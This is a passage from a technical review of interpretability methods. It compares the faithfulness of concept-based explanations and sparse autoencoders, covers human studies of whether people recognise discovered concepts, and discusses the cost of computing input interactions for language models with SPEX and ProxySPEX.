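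The ranking also depends on the network and the metric. On two other image classifiers, VGG11 and InceptionV3, the sparse autoencoder again had the lowest SURF-EMD, at 0.567 and 0.226. But on VGG11 it matched the network's top class for only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE.

In a test on estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.67 years and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The network's average error was 5.14 years.

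### Does a faithful autoencoder have real concepts?

A sparse autoencoder can reproduce outputs well without finding the features that the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) constructed artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

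They also ran a version of the random-concept check on language models, with two controls. The first fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest of the autoencoder. The second let the directions change, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or above. On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, the second control explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary training. On a test of editing facts in the model, the second control scored 0.73 and ordinary training scored 0.72.

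The second control is only partly random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can turn by 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. With completely fixed directions, the explained variance was only 58% and the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62. Training the directions therefore helps, but the second control shows that good scores are weak evidence for the particular directions an autoencoder learns.

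Another measure, CKNNA, fails a similar check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. CKNNA gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones, while TAPAScore and the paper's own matching scores clearly distinguished the trained autoencoders from the untrained one.

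### Building fidelity into the concepts

Instead of testing concepts afterwards, one can choose them to preserve the predictions. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty to NMF, so that the method minimises

½ · ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

The first term is the usual error in rebuilding the activations A. In the second, p and q are the network's predicted probabilities before and after rebuilding. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much p and q differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

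The results show how little good reconstruction guarantees. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-34 classifier:

| Method | Error in activations | KL divergence of predictions | Deletion score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

ICE rebuilt the activations best but the predictions worst. In a separate test on images the network had classified correctly, CRAFT's rebuilt activations preserved only 40% of the "train" predictions, while FACE's preserved all of them.

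Bhusal and colleagues offer a guarantee based on Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two sets of probabilities can differ for a given KL divergence. At an average divergence of 0.22, the limit still allows about a third of the probability to be on the wrong classes. They haven't tested whether people understand FACE's concepts as well as CRAFT's. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's most important concept was hair, while FACE's was facial features. Facial features might be what the network uses, but they are harder to recognise as a reason for the label.

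CRAFT does better than ICE on this deletion test, whereas SURF-EMD ranks ICE first. The networks, datasets and numbers of concepts differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other. The results for HU-MCD and MCD conflict more clearly. HU-MCD is more faithful on the deletion test in its own paper, but with SURF it is better only when both methods use few concepts, and MCD is better when they use many.

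### More concepts or a more complex surrogate

Adding concepts or using a more complicated surrogate can raise fidelity, but both make the explanation harder to follow. In FACE, the scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off. Kumar and Ahuja found that only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before also levelling off, while CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved slightly or got worse. Stopping where the scores level off is sensible, although that point does not measure how many concepts a person can use.

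Interactions have the same problem once the analyst keeps only the strongest effects. In the "green hand" example, all five non-zero effects are needed for an exact match:

| Effects kept | Output for the full sentence (actual value 2.1) | Largest error on any masked version | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "green hand" | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| and "new" | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| and all three words together | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.94 |
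| and "hand" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| and "green" | 2.1 | 0 | 1 |

Two effects give a good, readable approximation. Adding the third makes the approximation worse, because the −0.4 for redundancy partly offsets small positive effects that have not been included yet. So choosing the largest effects does not always give the best short explanation.

Real networks need longer lists of interactions. When Zhang and colleagues keep the 100 strongest, the typical error is about 5% of the typical spread in the output. This explanation is faithful, but few people could use it without a computer, because to predict the effect of masking two patches they would have to find the right terms among the 100 and add them.

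A more complex surrogate is itself harder to understand. By Kumar and Ahuja's count, SURF needs 200 arithmetic operations to get from the concepts to the outputs, while ICE's measure needs about 614,000 and ConceptSHAP's about 205 million. The number of operations is a crude measure of how hard a surrogate is for a person to understand, but no one could follow the last two by hand.

Sometimes a simple surrogate cannot be exact. Suppose water raises a logit only up to a limit of 1, and three photographs contain 0, 1 and 3 units of water. The correct contributions are 0, 1 and 1. The best single weight is 0.5, which gives 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so it is off by 0.5 on the second and third photographs. The reader must accept this error or learn an extra rule about the limit. Such effects are common in earlier layers, which is why SURF doesn't apply there.

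Because SURF is restricted to the last layer, a good score shows only that the explanation reproduces the final weighted sum. The explanation doesn't cover how the network turned pixels into activations. *FaCT* avoids this gap with a specially designed network in which each concept's activation is also a sum of contributions from pixels, but this doesn't help explain networks that are already trained.

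An explanation can easily be faithful, complete and simple at once if it doesn't have to be informative. The perfect explanation in the random-concept check has one concept per class and no error, but it amounts to saying that the classifier chose "waterbird" because the activations point in the "waterbird" direction. An explanation based on interactions can be just as uninformative. If the analyst treats the whole photograph as one variable, the output for the fully masked photograph and a single effect are enough to reproduce the model's outputs for the masked and unmasked photographs exactly.

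At the opposite extreme, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a full record of the network's computation always explains its output and even proves it correct, but is neither concise nor illuminating. It is hard to find a short explanation whose terms mean something to the reader beyond the class name.

### The methods compared

Each method guarantees something different, and the meaning of its concepts comes from a different place:

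| Method | What the construction guarantees | Over which inputs | What it assumes | Who supplies the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interactions | All effects together match the output, exactly or within a tolerance | All masked versions of one input | The variables, baseline values and output scale are suitable | Whoever divides the input into variables |
| Network dissection | A measured overlap between a unit and a label, but nothing about the output | The probe dataset | Concepts line up with single units | The people who labelled the probe dataset |
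| TCAV | A correct count of images for which a small step raises the logit | Images of one class, at one layer | The example images differ from the others only in the concept | The analyst who collects the examples |
| Discovery by clustering or factorisation | A close fit to the activations, if the fitting succeeds | Usually images of one class | The layer, patches and number of concepts are suitable | A person who names the patches |
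| Sparse autoencoders | A limit or penalty on active features, with no guarantee of finding the true ones | Data similar to the training data | Activations are sums of a few feature directions | A person or language model that describes the examples |

Interactions give the strongest guarantee about the output, but for the narrowest set of inputs. The other methods describe many images at once but guarantee much less.

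No published study appears to have compared interactions with dissection, TCAV or discovered concepts on the same model. Zhang and colleagues state that interactions transfer better between inputs and models than individual neurons do, but they measured only interactions. *SPEX* (2025), the predecessor of ProxySPEX, compares its fidelity with LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values, which score input variables and don't look for concepts inside the network.

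A fair comparison would need a task that doesn't favour either definition. For the Waterbirds classifier, each explanation could predict how much the logit changes when someone pastes the same gull onto a forest background. Each prediction would be compared with the change measured on the edited photograph, so the result wouldn't depend on masking a patch or rebuilding the activations.

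## Do people recognise the concepts that these methods produce?

People always supply the names in a concept explanation, but at different stages. In network dissection and TCAV, the labels exist before the analysis. When a method discovers concepts, people name them afterwards. For interactions, the analyst supplies the names while dividing the input into variables.

For a network that detects glasses, Zhang and colleagues marked nine parts on each face: forehead, left eye, right eye, nose, left cheek, right cheek, mouth, chin and hair. Every interaction is a set of these parts, so anyone can read it, but none of the parts is "glasses". If the network responds to the frames, the interaction might be {left eye, right eye, nose}, and the reader has to guess whether the frames, a reflection or the eyes themselves matter.

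The hand-selected phrases used for language models are just as readable, but the grid blocks used for ordinary photographs have no names. So how readable an interaction is depends on work the annotators did beforehand.

Naming the parts also doesn't explain their combinations. Nine parts form 502 sets of two or more, and even familiar parts can form a puzzling set. For example, the handle, front wheel and front frame together usually lowered the "motorbike" score.

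### Recognising concepts that people have labelled

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether people easily recognise concepts that other people have labelled. They used explanations that add up scores for labelled concepts. One such explanation of the prediction "bedroom" has 37 terms, including +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. The words are all familiar, but it is hard to see why sky should suggest a bedroom.

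The participants were 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw ten photographs. Three groups received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they saw in the photograph. The page used these ticks to calculate scores for four types of scene, and the participants then guessed which type the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images for each type of scene instead of concepts.

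| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct predictions of the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row shows how often the participants' ticks gave the model's class the highest score. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct ticks lead to the model's prediction, so perfect recognition would have scored 100%. The shortfall of about 35 points is therefore entirely due to mistakes in recognising the concepts.

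The five-point advantage over example images is small and could easily be due to chance, given roughly 30 people in each group and standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

Longer lists reduced recognition, perhaps partly because people hurried. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept on lists of 8 and 1.4 seconds on lists of 32. The recognition figure counts only missed concepts as errors, so someone who ticked every box would have scored 100%.

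Participants then saw how many of the model's predictions each length of explanation explained correctly, and chose the length they wanted. Given five options, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32, but their results would support a lower limit, because nearly three-quarters of the participants wanted 16 or fewer and the predictions were no better with 32 than with 8. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that developers who are debugging a model may accept longer explanations. Even so, the 100 interactions that Zhang and colleagues keep for each input are far more than most of these participants wanted.

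### Recognising discovered concepts

A discovered concept has no label, so researchers test whether people see what its examples have in common. Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in a study with 41 people. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five groups of example images. Each group represented a different concept from the same class, and participants chose the group they thought the region belonged to. They also marked the groups they recognised and described each in one or two words.

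| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that people recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts that people recognised and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

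The results for MCD show why concepts need to be distinguishable as well as recognisable. People recognised half of its concepts but could hardly tell them apart, and their descriptions of different concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same concept. If five groups of pictures all seem to show frog skin, people can easily name each group, but the names don't help explain a prediction.

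HU-MCD did best on every measure, but some of its advantage may come from how it displays concepts. MCD highlights blocky regions that often cut across objects, whereas HU-MCD's regions follow the outlines of objects. Showing MCD's concepts with the same outlines would separate the effect of the display from the effect of the concepts themselves.

The accuracy figures also need some caution. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the rate for picking one group at random, which raises the averages. Participants could choose up to three groups, so someone who always chose three at random would include the right one 60% of the time. Even so, people failed to recognise about a third of HU-MCD's concepts.

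Intruder tests are a common alternative. Participants see several examples of one concept and one example of something else, and have to find the odd one out. With five pictures, a random guess is right 20% of the time. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), participants found the intruder 88% of the time. They also named the concepts accurately, although they agreed less about concepts for dog breeds.

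*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports 100% accuracy on a harder version of the intruder task, in which the intruder strongly activated another concept from the same neuron. The study had only eight participants, three of them experts. They agreed with suggested labels 97% of the time, or one disagreement in 32 answers. Agreeing with a suggested label is easier than thinking of it independently, so this figure probably overstates how clear the concepts were.

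The difficulty of the task depends heavily on the choice of intruder, since a piece of a dog is easy to spot among pieces of a lorry. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) took the intruder from another concept in the same class and found that people could still identify it. Splitting concepts into sub-concepts, as CRAFT does, made the task significantly easier for laypeople but not for experts in machine learning.

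### Recognising the features of sparse autoencoders

People recognise the features of sparse autoencoders less reliably. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran an intruder test on themselves, using 56 features from a small language model. Each question showed four short texts that activated a feature and one, the intruder, that did not. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

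Participants' accuracy rose to 78% when the texts came from the 10% of examples that activated the feature most strongly. Researchers often illustrate a feature with its strongest examples, which can make it look clearer than it is in most texts that activate it.

A feature can also pass an intruder test for a trivial reason. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test for a model that predicts protein structures, with a language model as the judge. A simple rule that compared only the amino acids highlighted in the examples was slightly more accurate than the judge (36.3% against 34.3%). Of the 17 features that passed with the language model, 16 also passed with a rule of this kind. It may be correct to say that a feature responds to one amino acid, but that is much less interesting than a biological function.

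An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check, so researchers usually let a language model judge them. Several small studies suggest that this works reasonably well:

- Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between their own scores and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They mostly found the features easier to recognise than the language model did.
- In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the automated procedure on 30 features. Their individual predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was lower, at 0.74.
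- In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether interpretations of 40 features were plausible. They agreed with the automated verdict on 38 and 37 features, and with each other on 37.

The evidence is weaker for images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had a language model guess a feature's concept from captions of image patches, then use that guess to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. They asked 16 people to do a similar task for two features, which the language model had named "branches" and "water". Most people found the same concepts, but they predicted the responses less well than the language model did, with average scores of 0.51 and 0.63 compared with its 0.66 and 0.88.

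On the 14 images compared, human and automated scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. That interval is too wide to conclude that the language model is a good substitute for people.

Chiaburu and colleagues then scored 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset. All of them reconstructed the activations well, with an R² of 0.89 or more, but their average scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. The scores may be low partly because the captions leave out visual details. Other common measures, such as how few features are active at once, did not correlate strongly with the scores either. An analyst therefore can't infer from sparsity or accurate reconstruction that people will understand an autoencoder's features.

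High readability scores can also be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random autoencoders that scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. People and language models are good at finding a common theme in a set of examples, even when training had little influence on how the examples were grouped.

### Interactions and human intuition

Neither Li and Zhang's 2023 paper nor Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper reports a test of whether people recognise interactions. Li and Zhang describe their findings as "partially aligned with human intuition", but this refers to general properties that people expect concepts to have, such as being few in number and recurring in different inputs. None of their four tests checks whether a person would recognise a particular interaction as a concept.

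This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' later concession that the phrases a language model learns "may differ from human intuition", because a network could use a small, stable set of phrases that make little sense to people.

An intruder test would not work well for interactions, because five faces that show only the eyes and nose obviously belong together, whatever the network does with them. A better test would show people two sets of words from the same prompt, one with a large interaction and one without, and ask which set the model treats as a unit. For "laws", "of" and "motion", the answer seems easy. Results for less familiar sets would show how often people recognise the model's units as phrases.

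### Must a model's concepts be human ones?

Zhang's group does not require interactions to match human concepts. The best argument for this position is that a network learns whatever reduces its training error, which need not match the concepts people use. A method that can return only familiar concepts will omit or mislabel any others the network has learned. For example, few people would think of the redundancy between "new" and "green hand" as a concept, but an explanation that leaves it out doesn't match the model's output for the full sentence.

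The opposing view is that explanations are meant for people to understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, adopts a definition of interpretability as the ability to present a model "in understandable terms to a human". An explanation that nobody can read fails by that definition, but the definition alone is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects it. A better argument is that the network already reproduces its own outputs perfectly. An explanation is useful because it adds something a person can understand and use, so an unreadable one adds very little.

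People's own impressions are not a sufficient test. Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their measured understanding. They also cite an estimate that only about 20% of evaluations in explainable AI involve people.

Paulo and Belrose take a position between the two. They call human judgement the "gold standard" but argue that a feature doesn't need a short description in words. They consider it enough for a person to grasp the feature intuitively and tell which examples activate it. Similarly, a birdwatcher may learn to tell two species apart before being able to describe the difference.

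This standard seems right for concepts that apply to many inputs, because it allows people to learn unfamiliar ones from examples. It is harder to apply to interactions between grid squares, because the squares contain different things in every photograph and so give people nothing consistent to learn. Such interactions can still be useful to a program that checks a model, even if they explain little to a person.

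Unreadable explanations are also less likely to mislead people than readable but false ones, such as one that cites "webbed feet" when the classifier uses only the background.

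## Can interactions be computed for large language models?

Extracting interactions exactly takes one model run for each of the 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with n variables. Ten variables take 1,024 runs, 20 take about a million and 30 take about a billion. At 100 runs per second, that is about ten seconds, three hours and four months. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs of tokens and 166,167,000 sets of three, and the number of possible sets of any size has 302 digits.

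No algorithm can compute the interaction among all n variables exactly without all 2ⁿ outputs, unless the analyst knows something about the function in advance. The interaction is a sum in which each output appears once, with a plus or minus sign, so if the analyst skips one masked input and guesses its output wrongly by 1, the interaction is also wrong by 1.

Computing exact Shapley values is a related problem, and Chen and colleagues note in their HarsanyiNet paper that it is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. An analyst who already had a short, exact list of interactions could easily get the Shapley values by splitting each effect equally among the inputs involved, so the hard part is finding the interactions. HarsanyiNet avoids the problem through its special architecture, which doesn't help with existing language models.

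These limits apply to exact answers for arbitrary functions. Researchers can still study fewer variables, or assume that the model has few interactions and look for those.

### Choosing ten variables

Zhang's group keeps n, the number of input variables, small. For language models, Zhang and colleagues select ten words or phrases by hand and leave the rest of the prompt visible. For photographs, their grid of 25 blocks would require 2²⁵, or about 34 million, runs per image. They call this "computationally intractable" and merge the blocks into 13 variables, which reduces the number of runs to 8,192. Qin and colleagues use all the words in a multiple-choice question and its options as variables, and treat the template around them as background. One of their examples has 13 such words.

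Ten tokens from a 1,000-token prompt form 45 pairs, so the analyst examines about one in 11,000 of the prompt's pairs. The other interactions still affect the results. If B is the set of tokens that always stay visible, the effect the analyst measures for a set S of selected tokens is

Σ over all L ⊆ B of I(S ∪ L)

This is why, when "hand" always stays visible, "green" has an effect of 1.8 instead of 0.1. With 990 background tokens, the sum has 2⁹⁹⁰ terms, and the analyst sees only their total.

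Qin and colleagues showed that the background matters in practice by changing only the template, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In one question, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the salient interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Some of this instability may come from the extraction procedure, since two runs on the same model and sentence can produce quite different lists of ANDs and ORs.

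Treating a phrase as one variable also hides how its words interact. If the analyst selects "green hand" as a phrase, its effect is 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.7 = 2.0. A model that added 1.0 for each word separately would give the same total. The effect of a hand-selected phrase is therefore no evidence that the model treats the words as a phrase.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues select variables to study how fine-tuning changes the distribution of interactions. They argue that for this purpose a small set of salient variables is often enough to get a stable distribution. This is plausible, although hand-picked words are not a random sample of the prompt. But selecting variables doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a "not" 600 words earlier affected the model's output, because the answer depends on whether the analyst selected that word.

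### Limiting the order

Another option is to keep all the variables but compute interactions only for small sets. The Harsanyi interactions of single tokens and pairs depend only on outputs with at most two tokens visible. Computing all of them for a 1,000-token prompt requires 500,501 model runs, and adding sets of three raises this to about 167 million.

Even the version with pairs has a serious weakness, because it masks at least 998 of the 1,000 tokens in every run. The effects are exact, but they describe how the model responds to an almost empty prompt.

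### Sampling masks

The usual alternative is to run the model on a random sample of masked inputs and fit a simple function to the outputs:

1. Draw random masks that hide each word with a probability of one half, and run the model on each masked prompt.
2. Make a table with one row per mask and one column per candidate interaction. For an AND, the entry is 1 if all its words are visible and 0 otherwise.
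3. Use the LASSO to find a small number of effects that reproduce the outputs.
4. Test the fitted function on new random masks.

This can work with far fewer runs than there are candidates. According to the theory of compressed sensing, which deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the number of runs needed grows with the number of non-zero effects but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. *ProxySPEX* uses this theory as a rough guide and sets the number of runs between 2n·log₂(n) and 8n·log₂(n) for an input of n words. For 512 words, this gives 9,216 to 36,864 runs.

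The fitting then becomes the bottleneck, because the table still needs a column for every candidate. In the *SPEX* tests, methods that list all candidates could handle sets of up to four words only for texts of at most 15 words. The limit was 31 words for sets of three and 63 words for pairs.

Random masks also rarely detect large ANDs. A set of three words is fully visible in one mask out of eight, but a set of 20 is fully visible in one out of about a million, so a sample of 20,000 masks would almost certainly include no such mask. Masking one word at a time would find these 20 words in about 1,000 runs, because masking any of them removes the effect. But it would miss ORs, whose effect remains as long as one word is visible. The best masks therefore depend on the kind of interaction, which the analyst doesn't know beforehand.

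### Fourier coefficients are not Harsanyi interactions

A group based at UC Berkeley developed SPEX (Spectral Explainer) and its successor ProxySPEX to find interactions in long inputs without listing all the candidates. Both methods write the output as a sum of Fourier coefficients F(S) instead of Harsanyi interactions:

v(x_T) = Σ over all S ⊆ N of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · F(S)

Each coefficient is added if an even number of its words are visible and subtracted if the number is odd. Every coefficient therefore contributes to every output, whereas a Harsanyi interaction contributes only when all its words are visible.

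Multiplying F(S) by (−2)^|S| gives a quantity that is easier to compare with a Harsanyi interaction. It is the joint effect of the words in S, averaged over all ways of showing or masking the other words. A Harsanyi interaction is the joint effect when all the other words are masked. In the "green hand" example, the values are:

| Set | Fourier coefficient | Average joint effect | Harsanyi interaction |
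| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| green | −0.425 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| hand | −0.475 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| new | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| green, hand | 0.375 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| green, new | −0.05 | −0.2 | 0 |
| hand, new | −0.05 | −0.2 | 0 |
| all three | 0.05 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

"Green" and "new" have a non-zero Fourier coefficient but no Harsanyi interaction, because they are redundant only when "hand" is also visible.

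A function can also be sparse in AND interactions but not in Fourier coefficients, or the reverse. A single AND of five words has 32 Fourier coefficients of equal size. The parity of five words has 31 AND interactions but only one Fourier coefficient apart from the constant.

The Berkeley group prefers Fourier coefficients because small errors in the outputs stay small. Computing Harsanyi interactions amplifies such errors, and *SPEX* reports that this makes an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius transform, developed by several of the same researchers, fail in practice. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues nevertheless list a sparse Möbius transform among the ways to make their method scale, with complexity proportional to nK·log(n) for K salient interactions. The failure reported in *SPEX* is a reason to doubt that this efficiency is achievable on real models.

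One can convert Fourier coefficients into Harsanyi interactions afterwards:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ over all T ⊇ S of F(T)

The conversion is exact if all the coefficients are exact, but omitting even small coefficients can change the interactions a lot. Suppose the analyst drops the three smallest coefficients in the example, each of size 0.05. The remaining ones still reproduce the eight outputs with an R² of 0.99. But after conversion, the three-word interaction is 0 instead of −0.4, so the explanation no longer includes the redundancy between "new" and "green hand".

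### How SPEX works

SPEX chooses its masks so that it can work out which sets matter without testing each one:

1. Create a family of 256 masks by combining eight random ones in all possible ways. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, each of which is the sum of many coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many totals contain just one of them.
2. Repeat the family with certain words switched from visible to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its words.
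3. Use the pattern of sign changes to identify the words. The switches follow an error-correcting code of a kind used in digital communications, so a few wrong signs don't prevent identification.
4. Subtract each identified coefficient from all the totals that contain it. This can leave a single large coefficient in other totals, so repeat the search until it finds no more.

SPEX uses three such families. For a text of about 1,000 words, it uses 56 versions of each family, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs. For up to 14 variables, exact extraction needs fewer runs than SPEX with these settings.

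The table shows the average fidelity (R²) on 10,000 random masks per text. Banzhaf values score single variables, and the last column gives the best result from a method that lists all sets up to a fixed order. The model is DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, for the film reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the other two datasets, which contain questions about passages of text.

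| Dataset | Number of variables | SPEX | Banzhaf values | All sets up to a fixed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
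| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX always does better than scores for single variables, so interactions clearly matter. It is not consistently better than listing all the sets of variables where that is feasible, but it can handle inputs that are too long for the other methods.

LIME did about as well as Banzhaf values. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did much worse, and its R² was below zero for most lengths. The test is somewhat unfair to SHAP because SHAP gives most weight to masks that hide very few or nearly all of the words.

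Such masks hardly ever occur in the test. If each of 1,000 words is kept with probability one half, nearly every random mask leaves between 450 and 550 words visible. The R² therefore describes the model's behaviour on texts with about half their words missing. It provides little information about the model's behaviour on the complete text, or on the text with a single word removed.

Still, SPEX can find combinations that an analyst might not think to select. One HotpotQA example had 128 sentences, which gives 341,376 possible sets of three. The strongest three-sentence interaction was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

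### ProxySPEX and later methods

ProxySPEX replaces the structured masks with random ones and fits a simpler model to the language model's outputs. The simpler model consists of gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without further runs of the language model, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' fidelity on film reviews and captioned images.

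*ProxySPEX* reports the same fidelity as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The tests included film reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words, and articles of 64 to 128 sentences. ProxySPEX's fidelity was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a LASSO fit with single variables. With these smaller numbers of runs, SPEX often did no better than the LASSO.

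The method relies on the trees finding large interactions through their smaller parts. In a sentiment task and a captioning task, removing one variable from one of the strongest interactions gave another of the strongest over 80% of the time. This is partly because the method uses Fourier coefficients. If a model has a single AND between "green" and "hand", and neither word has an effect alone, the coefficients for "green", "hand" and the pair are still equally large. The pattern is therefore compatible with Zhang's claim that models use a few ANDs, but it doesn't show that the smaller sets have Harsanyi interactions of their own.

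Trees do worse when the hierarchy is missing. The Berkeley group tested this with an artificial function made of ten parity terms, each over five randomly chosen variables. Parity is also a problem for Harsanyi interactions.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) speeds up another part of the process. It introduces ProxySHAP, which computes interaction indices directly from the leaves of the trees. This avoids the Fourier step in ProxySPEX, which can take time proportional to 4^d for trees of depth d, or about a million operations per tree at depth ten. The trees must still be trained on outputs from the language model.

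Computing interactions isn't always worth the extra evaluations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs for mathematics. A method that doesn't use interactions searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which searched 96 heads with 500. The comparison gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of the 5,000 evaluations used in its own paper, and it tested heads rather than words. Still, the result suggests trying a method without interactions first when the goal is only to find important parts.

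### Long answers

Interaction studies usually explain a single token. Zhang et al., Qin et al. and Lou et al. all define v(x) as the log odds of one next token. In many uses, language models produce answers hundreds of tokens long, which an analyst has to reduce to one number before computing interactions.

*SPEX* uses the average log probability of the original answer. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_L,

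v(x_T) = (1/L) · Σ from j = 1 to L of log p(y_j | x_T, y₁, …, y_(j−1))

A long answer changes what the interactions mean, but it doesn't increase the number of runs, because the model can compute all these probabilities in one run over the masked prompt and the original answer.

Averaging log probability over all the tokens in an answer can obscure a large change in the token that matters most. Suppose masking a word reduces the probability of "not" in a 200-token answer from 90% to under 2%, a fall of 4 in its log probability. The average falls by only 0.02. Masking another word might make the whole answer slightly less fluent and reduce each token's log probability by 0.05. The second word would then appear more important, although only the first affects the meaning.

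The model also receives the earlier part of the original answer when it predicts the later part. If the answer mentions Paris twice, the first mention makes the second easy to predict even after the analyst has masked the question. The score depends on the exact wording, so a masked prompt gets a low score if it leads the model to phrase the same answer differently. The analyst could instead have the model write a new answer for each mask and measure how similar its meaning is to the original, but with 200-token answers and 20,000 masks, the model would have to generate 4 million tokens.

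Another option is to explain each token separately, which requires no extra runs. A 200-token answer would then have 200 lists of interactions, which together may be long even if each one is short.

The published results give little evidence of how serious these problems are, because the model was prompted to keep its answers "as short as possible" on both question-answering datasets. Choosing variables is even harder for models that write out their reasoning, because the reasoning is part of the input by the time the model gives its answer. If the analyst leaves the reasoning visible, masking the question may have little effect, because the reasoning repeats it.

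### Costs compared with CAVs and sparse autoencoders

Interactions have to be computed again for every prompt, whereas a CAV or sparse autoencoder can be reused. Suppose an analyst fits CAVs by comparing 50 examples of a concept with 500 different sets of 50 random examples. This requires at most 25,050 runs of the model, and the linear classifiers need little compute to train. Measuring the concept's influence on a new input then takes one run and one gradient.

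A sparse autoencoder requires much more computation at the start. Training can take 500 million tokens, as in Ghosh and colleagues' largest run, or billions, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments. After training, finding the active features for a new prompt takes one run of the model and a small extra calculation.

The number of tokens the language model has to process allows a rough comparison. For a 1,000-token prompt with each token as a variable for SPEX and ProxySPEX:

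| Method | Runs per prompt | Tokens processed per prompt | Prompts explained with 500 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
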